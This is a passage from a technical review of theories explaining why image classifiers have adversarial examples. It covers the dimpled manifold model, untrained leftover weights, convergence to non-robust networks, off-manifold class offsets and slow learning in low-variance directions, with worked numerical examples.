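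*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that networks trained with different amounts of weight decay can have similar accuracy on ordinary images but different robustness. So regularisation can affect robustness without improving generalisation, which would not happen if it worked simply by curing overfitting. One of the researchers whom Galloway and colleagues had cited as dismissing regularisation told them privately that he thought adversarial examples were partly but not entirely due to overfitting.

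Overfitting also does not easily explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. In the black-and-white problem, the tilt depended on which noise images were in the training set, so a different set would have produced a different tilt. Yet Szegedy and colleagues found that perturbations built against one network often fool another trained on different images of digits. Later experiments even suggest that perturbations contain patterns that help predict the labels of new images, which accidental patterns in a training set could not do.

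The geometric claim could still be true. The preprocessed SVMs were strongly tilted and classified new digits well, and the same could be true of a deep network. But the objection rules out Tanay and Griffin's explanation that the boundary tilts because of overfitting. If overfitting is not the cause, something else about training must make networks sensitive to directions in which their data hardly vary.

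Researchers have also disagreed about whether adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples with their correct labels, removes the tilt. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that it does. The input gradient is generally perpendicular to the boundary, so if the boundary no longer leans toward low-variance directions, adversarial perturbations should stay closer to the image manifold. Stronger adversarial training did bring adversarial examples closer to the manifold. A year earlier, Galloway and colleagues had argued nearly the opposite. They argued that training on perturbed images makes the classes harder to separate, which encourages a network to use some low-variance directions to separate them completely. As evidence, they cited the rough, highly textured filters their network learned without weight decay.

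## The dimpled manifold model of how a boundary is learned

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, argued that ordinary training brings the decision boundary close to the data, whether or not the network overfits. In their model, training first pulls the boundary against the data manifold (clinging), then bends it slightly around the training examples (dimpling), so that it passes just below the examples of one class and just above those of the other. An adversarial perturbation moves an example a short distance off the manifold and across the boundary at the nearest dimple.

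They contrasted this with an older picture that they thought had misled researchers. In both pictures, the space of all possible images is a cube, and the data manifold is a flat, horizontal sheet halfway up it, with clusters of two classes scattered over the sheet. In the older picture, the boundary is a vertical wall that winds between the clusters, and the path from one class to the other runs a long way along the sheet. In the dimpled picture, the boundary is a nearly horizontal sheet that almost coincides with the data manifold.

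The paper's 2022 revision states the model as three testable claims. Natural images lie on a manifold with far fewer dimensions than the input space, the boundary passes very close to that manifold, and the gradient of the classifier's confidence is large and roughly perpendicular to the manifold. Shamir and colleagues regarded the first claim as common knowledge and tested the third by measuring the direction of perturbations on real images. They treated the second as equivalent to the known fact that almost every image has an adversarial example nearby. But that fact doesn't establish the claim, because a boundary can come close to every image they tested without staying close to the manifold between those images.

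### From a random boundary to a dimpled one

A network starts with random weights, so its first boundary has a random position and orientation. The model describes what happens next in a region of the manifold that contains examples of both classes:

1. Suppose the boundary passes well above the region. The network then gives every example there the same label, class 2, and gets all the class 1 examples wrong.
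2. Each class 1 example causes an update that raises its score, which pushes the boundary down toward the manifold. The class 2 examples are already on the correct side and leave the boundary alone.
3. Where the boundary starts below the manifold, the roles are reversed and the class 2 examples pull it up. Over several passes through the training data, the boundary comes to follow the manifold's shape.
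4. Once it is that close, small movements are enough to correct the remaining errors. Training pushes the boundary slightly below the class 1 examples and slightly above the class 2 examples.

Shamir and colleagues compared the boundary to a thin sheet of metal that training shapes with many tiny hammer blows. The comparison omits the effect of correctly classified examples, which still get a little weight in the usual loss and push the boundary away. The boundary therefore stays close to the data only if misclassified examples pull it harder than correctly classified ones push it.

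Mickisch, Assion and colleagues had already described a similar process in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They found that most of the images a network misclassified after one epoch (a full pass through the training data) were ones it had also misclassified after the previous epoch. Training pushes the boundary toward these images until it passes some of them. The network then classifies those correctly, but the boundary is still very close to them.

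The model may also explain why training from different starting points might end with much the same boundary. A vertical wall must pass each cluster on one side or the other, and each choice makes it harder to fit the clusters further along. There are many such walls, and most are about equally bad. A horizontal sheet can dip under one cluster and rise over the next without conflict, as long as the clusters do not overlap, so there may be a single best shape. Shamir and colleagues offered this as an intuition, without proof.

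### Why a steep score keeps the dimples shallow

The dimples can stay shallow if the score changes quickly in the direction perpendicular to the manifold. Let u be a position on the manifold and z the height above it, and suppose that near the manifold the score is

f(u, z) = g(u) + s·z.

Here g(u) is the score of the data point at u, and s is the steepness of the score in the perpendicular direction. The boundary is where f = 0, at height z = −g(u)/s. It lies m/s below an example with score m and m/s above an example of the other class with score −m, so doubling the steepness halves the depth of every dimple.

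For example, a network that is 99% confident in its answer has a score of about 4.6, if the score is the usual logarithm of the odds. Take two neighbouring examples of opposite classes, one unit apart on the manifold, each classified with that confidence. The score must change by 9.2 between them. If it does so at a steady rate, the geometry depends on s as follows:

| Steepness s | Depth of the boundary below the class 1 example | Angle between boundary and manifold | Shortest step across the boundary | Share of that step's length along the manifold |
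|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 84° | 0.50 | 99% |
| 10 | 0.46 | 43° | 0.34 | 68% |
| 100 | 0.046 | 5° | 0.046 | 9% |

At a steepness of 1, the boundary is nearly vertical, and the shortest path across it runs along the manifold to the midpoint between the examples. At 100, the boundary is almost parallel to the manifold, and the shortest path is almost straight down.

But the network gives every point on the manifold the same score in all three rows, so all three fit the training data equally well. Shamir and colleagues argued that training leads to a steep score because the network can then fit the labels with a simpler, more gently bent boundary, and that networks can produce such steep scores because they add up so many inputs. However, the network has to learn the same g(u) in every row, so a gentler boundary does not make the pattern of labels along the manifold any simpler. Their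 argument needs a further reason why it is easier for networks to use the perpendicular directions, and they gave only an intuitive one. Later proofs for two-layer networks trace the steepness to random starting weights instead.

The formula also shows how the model relates to boundary tilting. Between two neighbouring examples of opposite classes, a dimpled boundary has to rise from below one to above the other, so it crosses the manifold at a shallow angle. Close up, it looks like Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary. With a steepness of 100, the score's gradient is about 85 degrees from the line between the two examples. This would be the deviation angle if those examples were the class means. Shamir and colleagues described the relationship in the same way. They said that tilting covers the simple case of two classes in two blobs, and that it appears in their experiment in the plane when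 one zooms in on two data points.

Tanay and Griffin blamed overfitting for the boundary lying close to the data, whereas under the dimpled manifold model this should happen in any network that starts with errors and corrects them. Mickisch and colleagues' results favour the second explanation, because the boundary kept moving closer to the images during phases of training when the test error was still falling, and overfitting would have made the test error rise.

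### Small perturbations that look like noise

In the model, the size of an adversarial perturbation is roughly the depth of a dimple, so whatever makes the dimples shallow also makes the perturbations small. Shamir and colleagues also use the model to address a paradox of adversarial examples, that a network can tell real cats from real guacamole even though every cat image is a tiny distance from an image the network labels as guacamole. In their account, the real images of cats and guacamole lie far apart on the manifold. Below the cat images is a vast region of "pseudo-guacamole", which the network labels as guacamole although no natural image looks like that.

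Perturbations should also look meaningless. A step along the manifold from a cat toward guacamole would make the picture green and mushy, but a perpendicular step has no component in that direction. A typical perpendicular direction in n dimensions spreads its length over all the coordinates, so a unit step changes each one by about 1/√n. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation with an L2 length of 0.5 would change each colour value by about 0.009, or a little over 2 on the 0–255 scale.

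This better explains why the perturbation doesn't look like guacamole than why it looks like noise. The input gradient is one particular direction, and the geometry doesn't require it to look random. Shamir and colleagues noted that the speckle comes partly from the choice of norm. Attacks limited by L∞ norm make large and small pixel changes the same size, which fills the background with noise. Attacks limited by L2 norm keep the gradient's proportions, and their perturbations follow the outline of the object, with a halo around it.

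The model also predicts that perturbations for different images of the same class have similar lengths, since the boundary runs roughly parallel to any cluster of cat images. Shamir and colleagues reported similar lengths. The prediction can hold only roughly across all natural images, because Mickisch and colleagues found that misclassified images lie much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones.

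Shamir and colleagues proposed, but did not test, that people don't make the same mistakes because human vision has learned where the manifold is, through millions of years of evolution and a childhood spent looking only at natural images. In their account, human vision interprets each image as the nearest natural one, which discards any change perpendicular to the manifold.

They extended the argument to the frequent finding that robust networks are less accurate. Making a network robust means limiting how steeply its score can change. A less steep score requires deeper dimples, so the boundary has to bend more sharply between neighbouring examples of opposite classes. They argued that this makes training harder and reduces accuracy. In the table above, lowering the steepness from 100 to 1 increases the boundary's rise between the two examples from 0.092 to 9.2. Both boundaries still classify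 the data identically, so the loss of accuracy follows only if networks find sharply bent boundaries harder to learn.

### Adversarial training as deeper dimples

Adversarial training is hard to explain in the older picture, where the boundary lies halfway between the cat and guacamole images and each adversarial example has to cross it toward the other class. Adding these examples to the training set with their correct labels would fill the gap between the classes and leave no room for a new boundary. In the dimpled model, adversarial examples made from cats move down and those made from guacamole move up, so the gap along the manifold stays open.

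Suppose the original boundary is a distance ε from each image and the attack goes another ε beyond it. The adversarial examples then lie 2ε from the originals, and the new training set is a thickened version of the manifold. Each dimple has to be about 2ε deeper than before to put these examples on the correct side. Shamir and colleagues used this to explain why adversarial training takes longer, since deeper dimples require more adjustments to the boundary. They also used it to explain why accuracy on ordinary images can fall, since a boundary that turns more sharply may miss some small clusters.

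Deeper dimples also change the direction of the perturbations. Perturbations that fool a standard network look like noise, while those that fool an adversarially trained network often look like the attacker's target class. In the dimpled manifold model, adversarial training increases the perpendicular distance to the boundary but hardly changes the distance along the manifold, so a larger share of the gradient points along the manifold. In the table above, reducing the steepness from 100 to 10 makes the dimple ten times deeper and raises the along-manifold share of the shortest step from 9% to 68%.

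Several results agree with this. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* found that adversarial training brings adversarial examples closer to the image manifold. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas and Bordt (2023) proved that a model's input gradients lie approximately on the manifold if it is more robust to off-manifold changes than to on-manifold ones. They then confirmed that robust networks have this property, whether they were made robust by adversarial training, by penalising large gradients or by averaging over random noise. Networks that were more robust off the manifold also tended to have gradients that matched human perception better.

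Their result is also hard to reconcile with part of the model. Shamir and colleagues held that adversarial training deepens the dimples and otherwise changes the boundary little. But if a network is more robust off the manifold than on it, the shortest path to the boundary now runs along the manifold, so the boundary resembles the old vertical wall more than a sheet with dimples.

Most directions in input space lead off the manifold, so random noise is mostly perpendicular to it. Shamir and colleagues therefore expected training on noisy images to deepen the dimples too. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) trained a network to tell whether a drawn curve crosses itself. Adding noise to the training images made pixel attacks about 90% less effective, supporting this expectation. Most of the remaining errors were on curves that people would also find difficult.

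The claim about sharper turns has less support. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the boundary around CIFAR-10 test images for networks with and without adversarial training. Adversarial training moved the boundary away from the images, as the model predicts, but also made it flatter, both near adversarial examples and at boundary points between pairs of test images. This result does not quite refute the model, because the sharpest bends should be on the slopes between neighbouring dimples, where few of these measurements are likely to fall. But it does not support the idea that adversarially trained networks lose accuracy because their boundaries have to bend more.

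Paiton and colleagues also recorded which classes lie across the boundary in up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions around each image. After adversarial training, these neighbouring classes were more varied for eight of the ten classes, and the researchers judged that they reflected similarity of meaning less than before. If the training had turned perturbations toward the manifold, one might have expected the classes neighbouring cat images to be mostly similar animals. But the shortest step could still lead to a similar class, as the dimpled manifold model requires, with the variety coming from longer steps.

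### The boundary during training

Shamir and colleagues began with spaces small enough to draw, where they showed that a boundary can cling to the data and then form dimples. The data lay on a line in the plane in one experiment and on a flat sheet in three dimensions in another. In both, a two-layer network with 4,000 hidden units learned to separate two classes over 200 epochs. The boundary moved from its random starting position to the line or sheet, followed it closely, and then bent around the examples. By the end, the shortest path across the boundary was nearly perpendicular to the line or sheet.

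It is less certain how far this carries over to images. A line divides the plane into two sides and a sheet divides three-dimensional space, so "above" and "below" have a literal meaning in these experiments. But a line does not divide three-dimensional space, and an image manifold with thousands of perpendicular directions does not divide the space around it either. A boundary can still stay close to such a manifold, but training must also determine which of those directions the boundary faces at each point, and this can vary from place to place. Neither experiment tested this, because the line and the sheet each have only one perpendicular direction.

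They also built strongly curved manifolds in a space of 3,072 dimensions, the same number as CIFAR-10. Each data point started as a short list of numbers, and its class depended on whether their average was below one half. They then mixed the numbers and passed them through sine waves of different frequencies to produce the 3,072 coordinates. Two fully connected networks reached 90% and 92% accuracy. Among 300 sampled points, the closest pair was about 25 units apart. The adversarial perturbations had an average length of 0.55 for one network and 0.49 for the other, far too short to reach another data point.

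However, these data are an odd substitute for photographs. Natural images have close neighbours, such as the same scene slightly brighter. Two unrelated points whose coordinates come from sine waves would typically be about 28 units apart, so even the closest pair had almost nothing in common.

Kindermans and Staats offer better evidence that the general picture holds on a curved manifold of recognisable images. They generated each 60 × 60 picture from a handful of numbers, so they knew the manifold exactly. Their network trained on 66 million pictures, none repeated, and reached 98.75% accuracy. A barely visible pixel attack reduced this to 12.86%, whereas the best attack that stayed on the manifold reduced it only to 94.8%. With so much training data, overfitting is unlikely to explain the errors. However, they did not track the boundary during training, so their results are evidence about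 its final position but not about how it got there.

#### Distance curves for real images

Shamir and colleagues trained ResNet50, a standard 50-layer network, on the real images of CIFAR-10 and measured the average distance from the test images to the boundary after each epoch. The distance fell quickly during the first few epochs, then fluctuated without falling further. They interpreted the fall as clinging and the fluctuation as dimples growing in different directions. They also saw a parallel between these two phases and the two reported in an earlier analysis of how information flows through a network during training, though that analysis did not include any boundary measurements.

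The curve is weak evidence for clinging, because in high dimensions the boundary starts close to the data. A flat, randomly oriented boundary through the all-black image typically lies about 1/√D of an image's length away from that image, where D is the number of coordinates. In two dimensions this is 71%, so the boundary must move far to reach the data. For CIFAR-10 it is 1.8%, slightly closer than the 2% to 3% that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found for trained networks. Shamir and colleagues acknowledged that the starting distance was small. For images, the more interesting question may be why training fails to push the boundary away.

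We also cannot infer the boundary's shape from its short distance to the images. That distance would shrink in the same way if the boundary were tilting, or if the perpendicular steepness were growing faster than the scores for any other reason. To confirm that the boundary clings to the manifold, we would need to measure whether it also follows the manifold between the images.

Mickisch and colleagues obtained somewhat different curves a year earlier. At each epoch, they used DeepFool to estimate the distance to the boundary for 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images. Their main example was a convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale pictures of clothes. The boundary was very close to the images before training and jumped away during the first epoch. It then moved steadily closer, even late in training, when accuracy barely changed. They reported the same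 general trend on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

The long approach after the first epoch fits the clinging phase well. Shamir and colleagues do not describe the initial jump, however, and the late decline differs from their flat second phase. The two studies used different networks and mostly different images, so either pattern might be more typical. Mickisch and colleagues also found that training and test images did not differ significantly in their distance from the boundary. If dimples formed tightly around individual training examples, test images should lie on the slopes, closer to the boundary. The dimples must therefore be broad enough to include new images of the same class, which a network also needs to generalise.

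When adversarial examples replaced half of each training batch, the distances to the boundary stayed high after the first epoch and fell only slightly. On MNIST they rose a little, to nearly twice the distance under standard training. Mickisch and colleagues concluded that the same networks could keep the boundary further away, so a lack of capacity did not explain why it came close under standard training.

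#### Transfer between networks

Shamir and colleagues proposed a geometric interpretation of a well-known experiment in which a network learns from deliberately mislabelled adversarial examples. They left open the major question of why adversarial perturbations so often fool networks with different structures and training data, but hoped that the shape of the image manifold, which all these networks share, would help answer it.

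The shared manifold alone probably doesn't explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Two boundaries can both stay close to it and still face different perpendicular directions. CIFAR-10 has roughly 3,000 such directions, and two chosen at random would be nearly at right angles, so a perturbation that crosses one boundary would barely approach the other. For transfer to be common, something must lead different networks to become steep in similar directions. The argument that there is a single best dimpled boundary would explain this if it were correct, but it concerns only how high the boundary passes above or below each cluster, not which perpendicular direction counts as up.

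The dimples account for adversarial examples that leave the manifold. Shamir and colleagues also produced adversarial examples that stay on an approximation of the manifold, and found that these require much larger changes, which visibly make the image look more like the target class. Salvatore and colleagues argue that no account based only on leaving the manifold can be complete, since on-manifold adversarial examples also exist.

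## Why training leaves classifiers sensitive in directions without data

The dimpled manifold model requires the classifier's score to change steeply perpendicular to the data manifold. Shamir and colleagues gave only an intuitive reason why training would produce this steepness, and theorists have since proposed three causes. The network's weights in those directions may keep their random starting values because no training image changes them. The classes may differ slightly in off-manifold directions, so training would make the network respond to them. Or gradient descent may learn so slowly in directions of low variance that training ends before the boundary reaches a safe position. The proofs for all three concern networks far simpler than real image classifiers, and experiments have not settled which cause matters most for photographs.

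### Weights that training never changes

Take a linear score f(x) = w·x, trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss. A training example xᵢ with label yᵢ (+1 or −1) changes the weights by

Δw = η · yᵢ · xᵢ / (1 + exp(yᵢ w·xᵢ)),

where η is the learning rate. This change is always a multiple of xᵢ. If all the training examples lie in a flat subspace through the origin, every update lies in that subspace too, however long training continues. The part of w perpendicular to the subspace, w⊥, keeps its random starting value.

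Suppose that inputs have 1,000 coordinates of typical size 1, so their length is about √1000, or 32. The data occupy 100 dimensions and leave 900 empty. Each weight starts with a variance of 1/1000, a standard choice that gives scores of around 1. The squared length of w⊥ is then about 900/1000, so its length is about 0.95, and moving along w⊥ changes the score by 0.95 per unit of distance. For an input with a score of 2, which corresponds to 88% confidence, an off-manifold step of

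2 / 0.95 ≈ 2.1

is enough to reach the boundary. That is 7% of the input's length. The weights that produce the score of 2 can be much smaller than the leftover ones, since a weight of 2/32, or 0.06, along the input itself is enough.

### Random networks before training

An untrained classifier with random weights is already fragile. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) starts from the fact that a flat, randomly oriented boundary in a high-dimensional space passes close to any given input. In the example above, the untrained score and the gradient's length are both about 1, so a step of length about 1 reaches the boundary.

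They proved that random ReLU networks behave similarly. A ReLU neuron outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Although such a network isn't linear, its gradient hardly changes within a fairly large region around any given input x. A step along the gradient of length on the order of ‖x‖/√d, where d is the number of input coordinates, therefore changes the sign of the score with high probability. Daniely and Shacham (2020) had proved this for networks whose layers get narrower, in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) then removed that condition for two-layer networks, in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) extends this work to convolutional networks.

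Bartlett and colleagues also proved that these results fail if the number of layers grows fast enough with the input dimension, because a random network's output is then almost constant, which rules out adversarial examples. More importantly, nobody uses untrained networks as classifiers, so the results matter only if some of the randomness remains after training.

### Two-layer networks on a flat data manifold

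Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that it does in a simple kind of trained network. The network has m hidden neurons and the score

N(x) = Σ uᵢ · max(0, wᵢ·x).

The first-layer weights wᵢ start with variance 1/d. The output weights uᵢ are set randomly to +1/√m or −1/√m and stay fixed. The data lie in a subspace of dimension d − ℓ, so, as in the linear model, gradient descent never changes a neuron's weights in the ℓ directions orthogonal to it.

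Their first theorem says that at any point of the data subspace, the off-manifold part of the input gradient has a length of at least

√( (k/m) · (ℓ/d) / 2 ),

where k is the number of neurons that are active at that point. With half the neurons active and 900 of 1,000 directions empty, this is 0.47, about half the steepness of the linear model. The theorem can fail only for unlucky starting weights, with a probability of at most e^(−ℓ/16). It puts no condition on the number of training examples, their labels or the length of training.

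A steep gradient does not guarantee a nearby adversarial example, because neurons can switch on or off along the way and cancel the effect. The second theorem avoids this by choosing the direction of the perturbation carefully. For an input with a positive score, the proof goes as follows:

1. Add the off-manifold weights of all neurons with negative output weights, and subtract those of all neurons with positive ones. The result is the perturbation's direction.
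2. Random weight vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other if there are enough empty directions. A step in the chosen direction therefore raises the input of every negative neuron and lowers or leaves unchanged that of every positive one.
3. The positive neurons cannot raise the score, and the negative neurons that were already active lower it steadily, so a long enough step changes its sign.

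The same direction works for every point in the subspace, and only the necessary length varies. That length is at most

8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ),

where k′ is the number of active neurons that push toward the other class. If the two ratios are fixed, this bound doesn't grow with d, except through the score, while the length of an image grows like √d. Melamed and colleagues argue that the scores of the least confident training images stay small, because the logistic loss gives almost no further push once a score is large.

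The guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. In the 1,000-dimensional example, with a score of 2 and a quarter of the neurons pushing the other way, the bound on the perturbation's length is 95, three times the length of the input. The theorem also requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)·log(m²d), so with 900 empty directions it covers at most three hidden neurons. For an ImageNet-sized input with nearly all directions empty, it covers only around 200. Melamed and colleagues call this condition a limitation of their proof technique. The actual perturbations are probably much shorter, since the gradient bound of 0.47 suggests a step of about 4.

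Real images vary slightly in most off-manifold directions, but in some they don't vary at all. For example, some corner pixels are black in every MNIST training image, so a fully connected network never trains its weights for them. In CIFAR-10, Melamed and colleagues found that 98 principal components contain 90% of the variance and 216 contain 95%, which leaves 5% for all the other directions. Each filter in a convolutional network covers only a few pixels, and small patches of photographs vary at least slightly in every direction, so few weights, if any, would stay completely untrained.

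The proof also requires a flat manifold. A circle is one-dimensional, but its points span a plane, and the direction perpendicular to it at one point is tangent to it at another. On a curved manifold, training on some images may therefore change weights that training on others would not. Melamed and colleagues left open the question of which curved manifolds have small perpendicular perturbations. They also left proofs for deeper trained networks to future work, though their experiments included some of these networks.

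#### Smaller starting weights and weight decay

If leftover weights cause the sensitivity, shrinking them should reduce it. Melamed and colleagues proved that when the starting weights have standard deviation β, the off-manifold gradient is at most β√(2kℓ/m). The standard choice is β = 1/√d. Reducing β to 1/(d√2), which is about 45 times smaller when d = 1,000, limits the gradient to at most 1/√d. An off-manifold step must then be about as long as the input to change the score by 1.

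An L2 penalty has the same effect more slowly. Each training step multiplies the leftover weights by (1 − ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the penalty, and the data do not restore them. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, the weights take about 380,000 steps to become 45 times smaller.

They first tested both remedies, smaller starting weights and an L2 penalty, on 7 points on a line in the plane and 25 points on a flat sheet in three dimensions. Under default settings, the boundary passed close to the points. Either remedy moved it much further away in the direction perpendicular to the line or sheet.

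They also trained a three-layer network on MNIST digits reduced to 32 principal components, and on random points from a 28-dimensional sphere in 784 dimensions. They divided the first layer's starting weights by larger and larger factors, then attacked 200 points with PGD. With smaller starting weights, off-manifold and unrestricted perturbations had to be larger to succeed, while on-manifold ones hardly changed. This matches the theory well, but both datasets were built to have no variation at all in most directions.

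### What training converges to

Haldar and colleagues replied in their paper on the dimension gap that the effect of leftover weights vanishes if training runs to convergence. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, further training keeps lengthening its weight vector while the direction settles. In the limit, each hidden neuron's weight vector is a weighted sum of training examples. If the examples lie in a subspace, so does their sum, and the leftover weights become a negligible share of the total.

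This is correct, but training may take a very long time to get near the limit. In the linear example, the off-manifold step becomes as long as the input only when the score reaches 30, where the logistic loss is about 10⁻¹³. Under plain gradient descent, the score grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so reaching 30 takes roughly a trillion times as many steps as reaching 2. Haldar and colleagues accept that starting weights matter in finite training, but do not think they are the main cause.

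Convergence doesn't guarantee robustness either. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, give an example with d training points, each on its own coordinate axis at distance √d from the origin, and half of them in each class. They compare two networks with one neuron per point:

- In the first network, each neuron has a negative bias, so that it is active only near its own point. Changing a label takes a step of at least √d/2, or 15.8 for d = 1,000.
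- In the second network, the weights are half as large and the biases are zero. It gives the same scores at the training points, but each point lies exactly at the threshold of all the other neurons. A small step can switch on half of them at once, so a perturbation of length 2.8 changes the label for any d.

Training tends toward networks that fit the data with small weights, so it favors the second network. Vardi and colleagues proved that training likewise leads to a sensitive network whenever the m training points are nearly perpendicular to each other and not too numerous, even though a robust network exists. If the classes are balanced, one perturbation of length on the order of √(d/m) changes the label of every training point. In experiments with many more points than the proof allows, a single small perturbation still changed the labels of at least 92% of them. Widening the network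 from 100 to 8,000 neurons made no significant difference.

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended this to new inputs. Their data form k clusters whose means are nearly perpendicular. They proved that the trained network classifies new points accurately, yet a perturbation of order √(d/k) changes its prediction on almost all of them. Adversarial examples therefore do not require overfitting. A network that withstands perturbations of √d/8 exists, but training does not find it. The √(d/k) perturbation depends only on the cluster means, so it transfers to any other network trained on the same kind of data.

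According to *Feature Averaging* (2024), the weakness arises because each neuron learns a weighted average of several useful features instead of a single one. The activation function also matters. Min and Vidal proved that a polynomial version of ReLU leads to robust networks on clustered data.

However, these perturbations run along the differences between clusters, so Haldar and colleagues count them as on-manifold. They can also be large enough that a person would probably notice them, since √(d/k) is about a third of the input's length with ten clusters. Haldar and colleagues therefore needed something more to explain faint off-manifold perturbations at convergence.

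### Small offsets between classes

That ingredient is a small shift in the off-manifold directions. In Haldar and colleagues' model, each class consists of one or more clusters. Each cluster is flat and d-dimensional, lies in a D-dimensional space, and has its own small random offset. In photographs, an offset might be a faint pattern shared by all the pictures in one cluster. Because the offset is the same throughout a cluster, the weights that respond to it act like an extra bias term during training. An attacker can change the input in those directions, even though the training data within a cluster never vary in them.

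Their main theorem concerns two-layer ReLU networks at convergence. Let g = D − d be the dimension gap, k the number of clusters, c the smaller class's share of them, and τ the typical size of the offset per coordinate. Up to constant factors, an off-manifold perturbation exists that changes the label and is no larger than

L2 length: d / (c·τ·√(k·g)), L∞ size: d·√(2 log 2g) / (c·g·τ).

If the offset's total length stays fixed while the gap grows, τ shrinks like 1/√g. The L2 bound then levels off, while the L∞ bound goes to zero because the same length is spread over more coordinates. These are upper bounds, so the smallest successful perturbation could shrink at a different rate. In the same setting, the network almost always classifies new inputs correctly. The offsets recur in new data from the same clusters, so the network is not overfitting by using them.

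Haldar and colleagues simulated 1,000 data points with 100 intrinsic dimensions and raised the ambient dimension. For each network, they found the attack strength that reduced accuracy to 10%. As the ambient dimension rose, this strength fell, as the theorem suggests, and a smaller part of the unrestricted perturbations lay along the manifold. Smaller starting weights or weight decay made the networks only slightly more robust and did not remove the off-manifold weakness.

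They widened the gap for real images in two ways. They added grey borders to MNIST and Fashion-MNIST pictures, which made the networks easier to fool. They also trained networks to tell dogs from churches in ImageNet photographs at 64, 128 and 320 pixels across. The number of coordinates rose from 12,288 to 307,200, but one estimate of the intrinsic dimension rose only from 21 to 23. Accuracy was around 99%, but networks trained at higher resolutions were more vulnerable.

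These image experiments are stronger evidence that the dimension gap matters than that offsets do. A grey border is identical in every picture, so it adds no difference between classes. Weights left over from initialization would explain the border result at least as well. The networks were also far from the convergence that the theorem assumes, which is an average loss below one divided by the number of training examples, or about 0.00002 for MNIST. Training stopped after 10 epochs or at a loss of 0.02.

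### Slow learning in low-variance directions

Using principal component analysis to remove redundant dimensions from images does not make networks as robust as expected if those dimensions were the whole problem. *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation. It redefines on-manifold directions as those in which the data vary a lot, and off-manifold directions as those in which they vary little. The explanation applies when the classes overlap in the high-variance directions, so that a classifier also needs the low-variance ones.

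They give the example of telling birds from insects. Wing length varies a lot and separates most of them, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. To classify these insects correctly, the classifier must also check for a beak.

Gradient descent learns the second feature slowly. It uses one step size for all directions, which must be small enough not to overshoot where the loss curves most sharply. The curvature in a direction grows with the variance of the data, so a step size that is safe for wing length is far too cautious for the beak. For logistic regression and a two-layer linear network, Haldar and colleagues proved that the number of steps needed in the low-variance directions grows with

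(σ_high / σ_low)²,

the squared ratio of the data's spread in the two kinds of direction. A ratio of 100 means about 10,000 times as many steps. The loss falls quickly at first, because wing length alone classifies most animals. If few animals overlap, training appears to have finished long before the classifier has properly learned to use the beak.

A small example shows what this does to the boundary. Let wing length x₁ run from −2 to 10 for birds and from −10 to 2 for insects, in arbitrary units. Let x₂ be 1 for animals with a beak and −1 for those without. The score x₁ + b·x₂ classifies every animal correctly once b exceeds 2, but the distances to the boundary keep changing:

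| Weight b on the beak | Distance from the closest animal | Distance from the average bird |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0.04 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 1.4 |
| Very large | 1.00 | 1.0 |

If training stops at b = 2.1, accuracy is perfect but the boundary almost touches the closest animals. Further training moves the boundary away from them. However, the average bird is farthest from the boundary at b = 2.1 and gets closer to it after that. In a linear model, slow learning therefore makes only borderline cases vulnerable, whereas almost every real image has an adversarial example nearby. A network's curved boundary might behave differently, but the proofs do not cover curved boundaries.

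Tanay and Griffin saw nearly the opposite fault in training. Their overfitted classifiers relied too much on low-variance directions, while Haldar and colleagues think ordinary training relies on them too little. They disagree partly because they measure different things. As b increases, the deviation angle rises from about 50 to 76 degrees. Tanay and Griffin, who measured distances from the class means, would call this increasing tilt, while Haldar and colleagues call it progress because they care about the closest examples. The disagreement also depends on whether the low-variance directions contain a real feature, like the beak, or chance patterns in the training set.

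#### Very long training

If the slow-learning account is right, networks should become more robust when training continues long after the loss is close to zero. Haldar and colleagues trained convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST for up to 1,000 epochs. They used the Adam optimiser with and without KFAC, a method that adjusts the step in each direction to the estimated curvature. Test accuracy soon stopped changing, but accuracy under the PGD attack kept rising, and rose faster with KFAC. For changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, accuracy under attack reached about 80% on MNIST and 40% on Fashion-MNIST. Mądry and colleagues had reported 3.5% for a normally trained MNIST network. On CIFAR-10, 4,000 epochs with Adam alone gave about 60% for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, where ordinary networks usually score zero.

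These figures are surprisingly high, and the attack may have failed for numerical reasons. Very long training makes a network extremely confident, and the loss gradient that PGD follows can then be so small that the computer rounds it to zero. When that happens, the attack fails even if the boundary is close. By contrast, Mickisch and colleagues measured distances with DeepFool, which uses the network's scores instead of the loss, and found that they kept shrinking late in training, though they may have trained for fewer epochs. An attack on the scores of Haldar and colleagues' networks would show whether the improvement is real.

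The improvement also disappeared when the networks included batch normalisation. Haldar and colleagues attribute this to such networks converging to a different solution. Many standard image networks use batch normalisation, so longer training would not make them robust even if the other results hold up.

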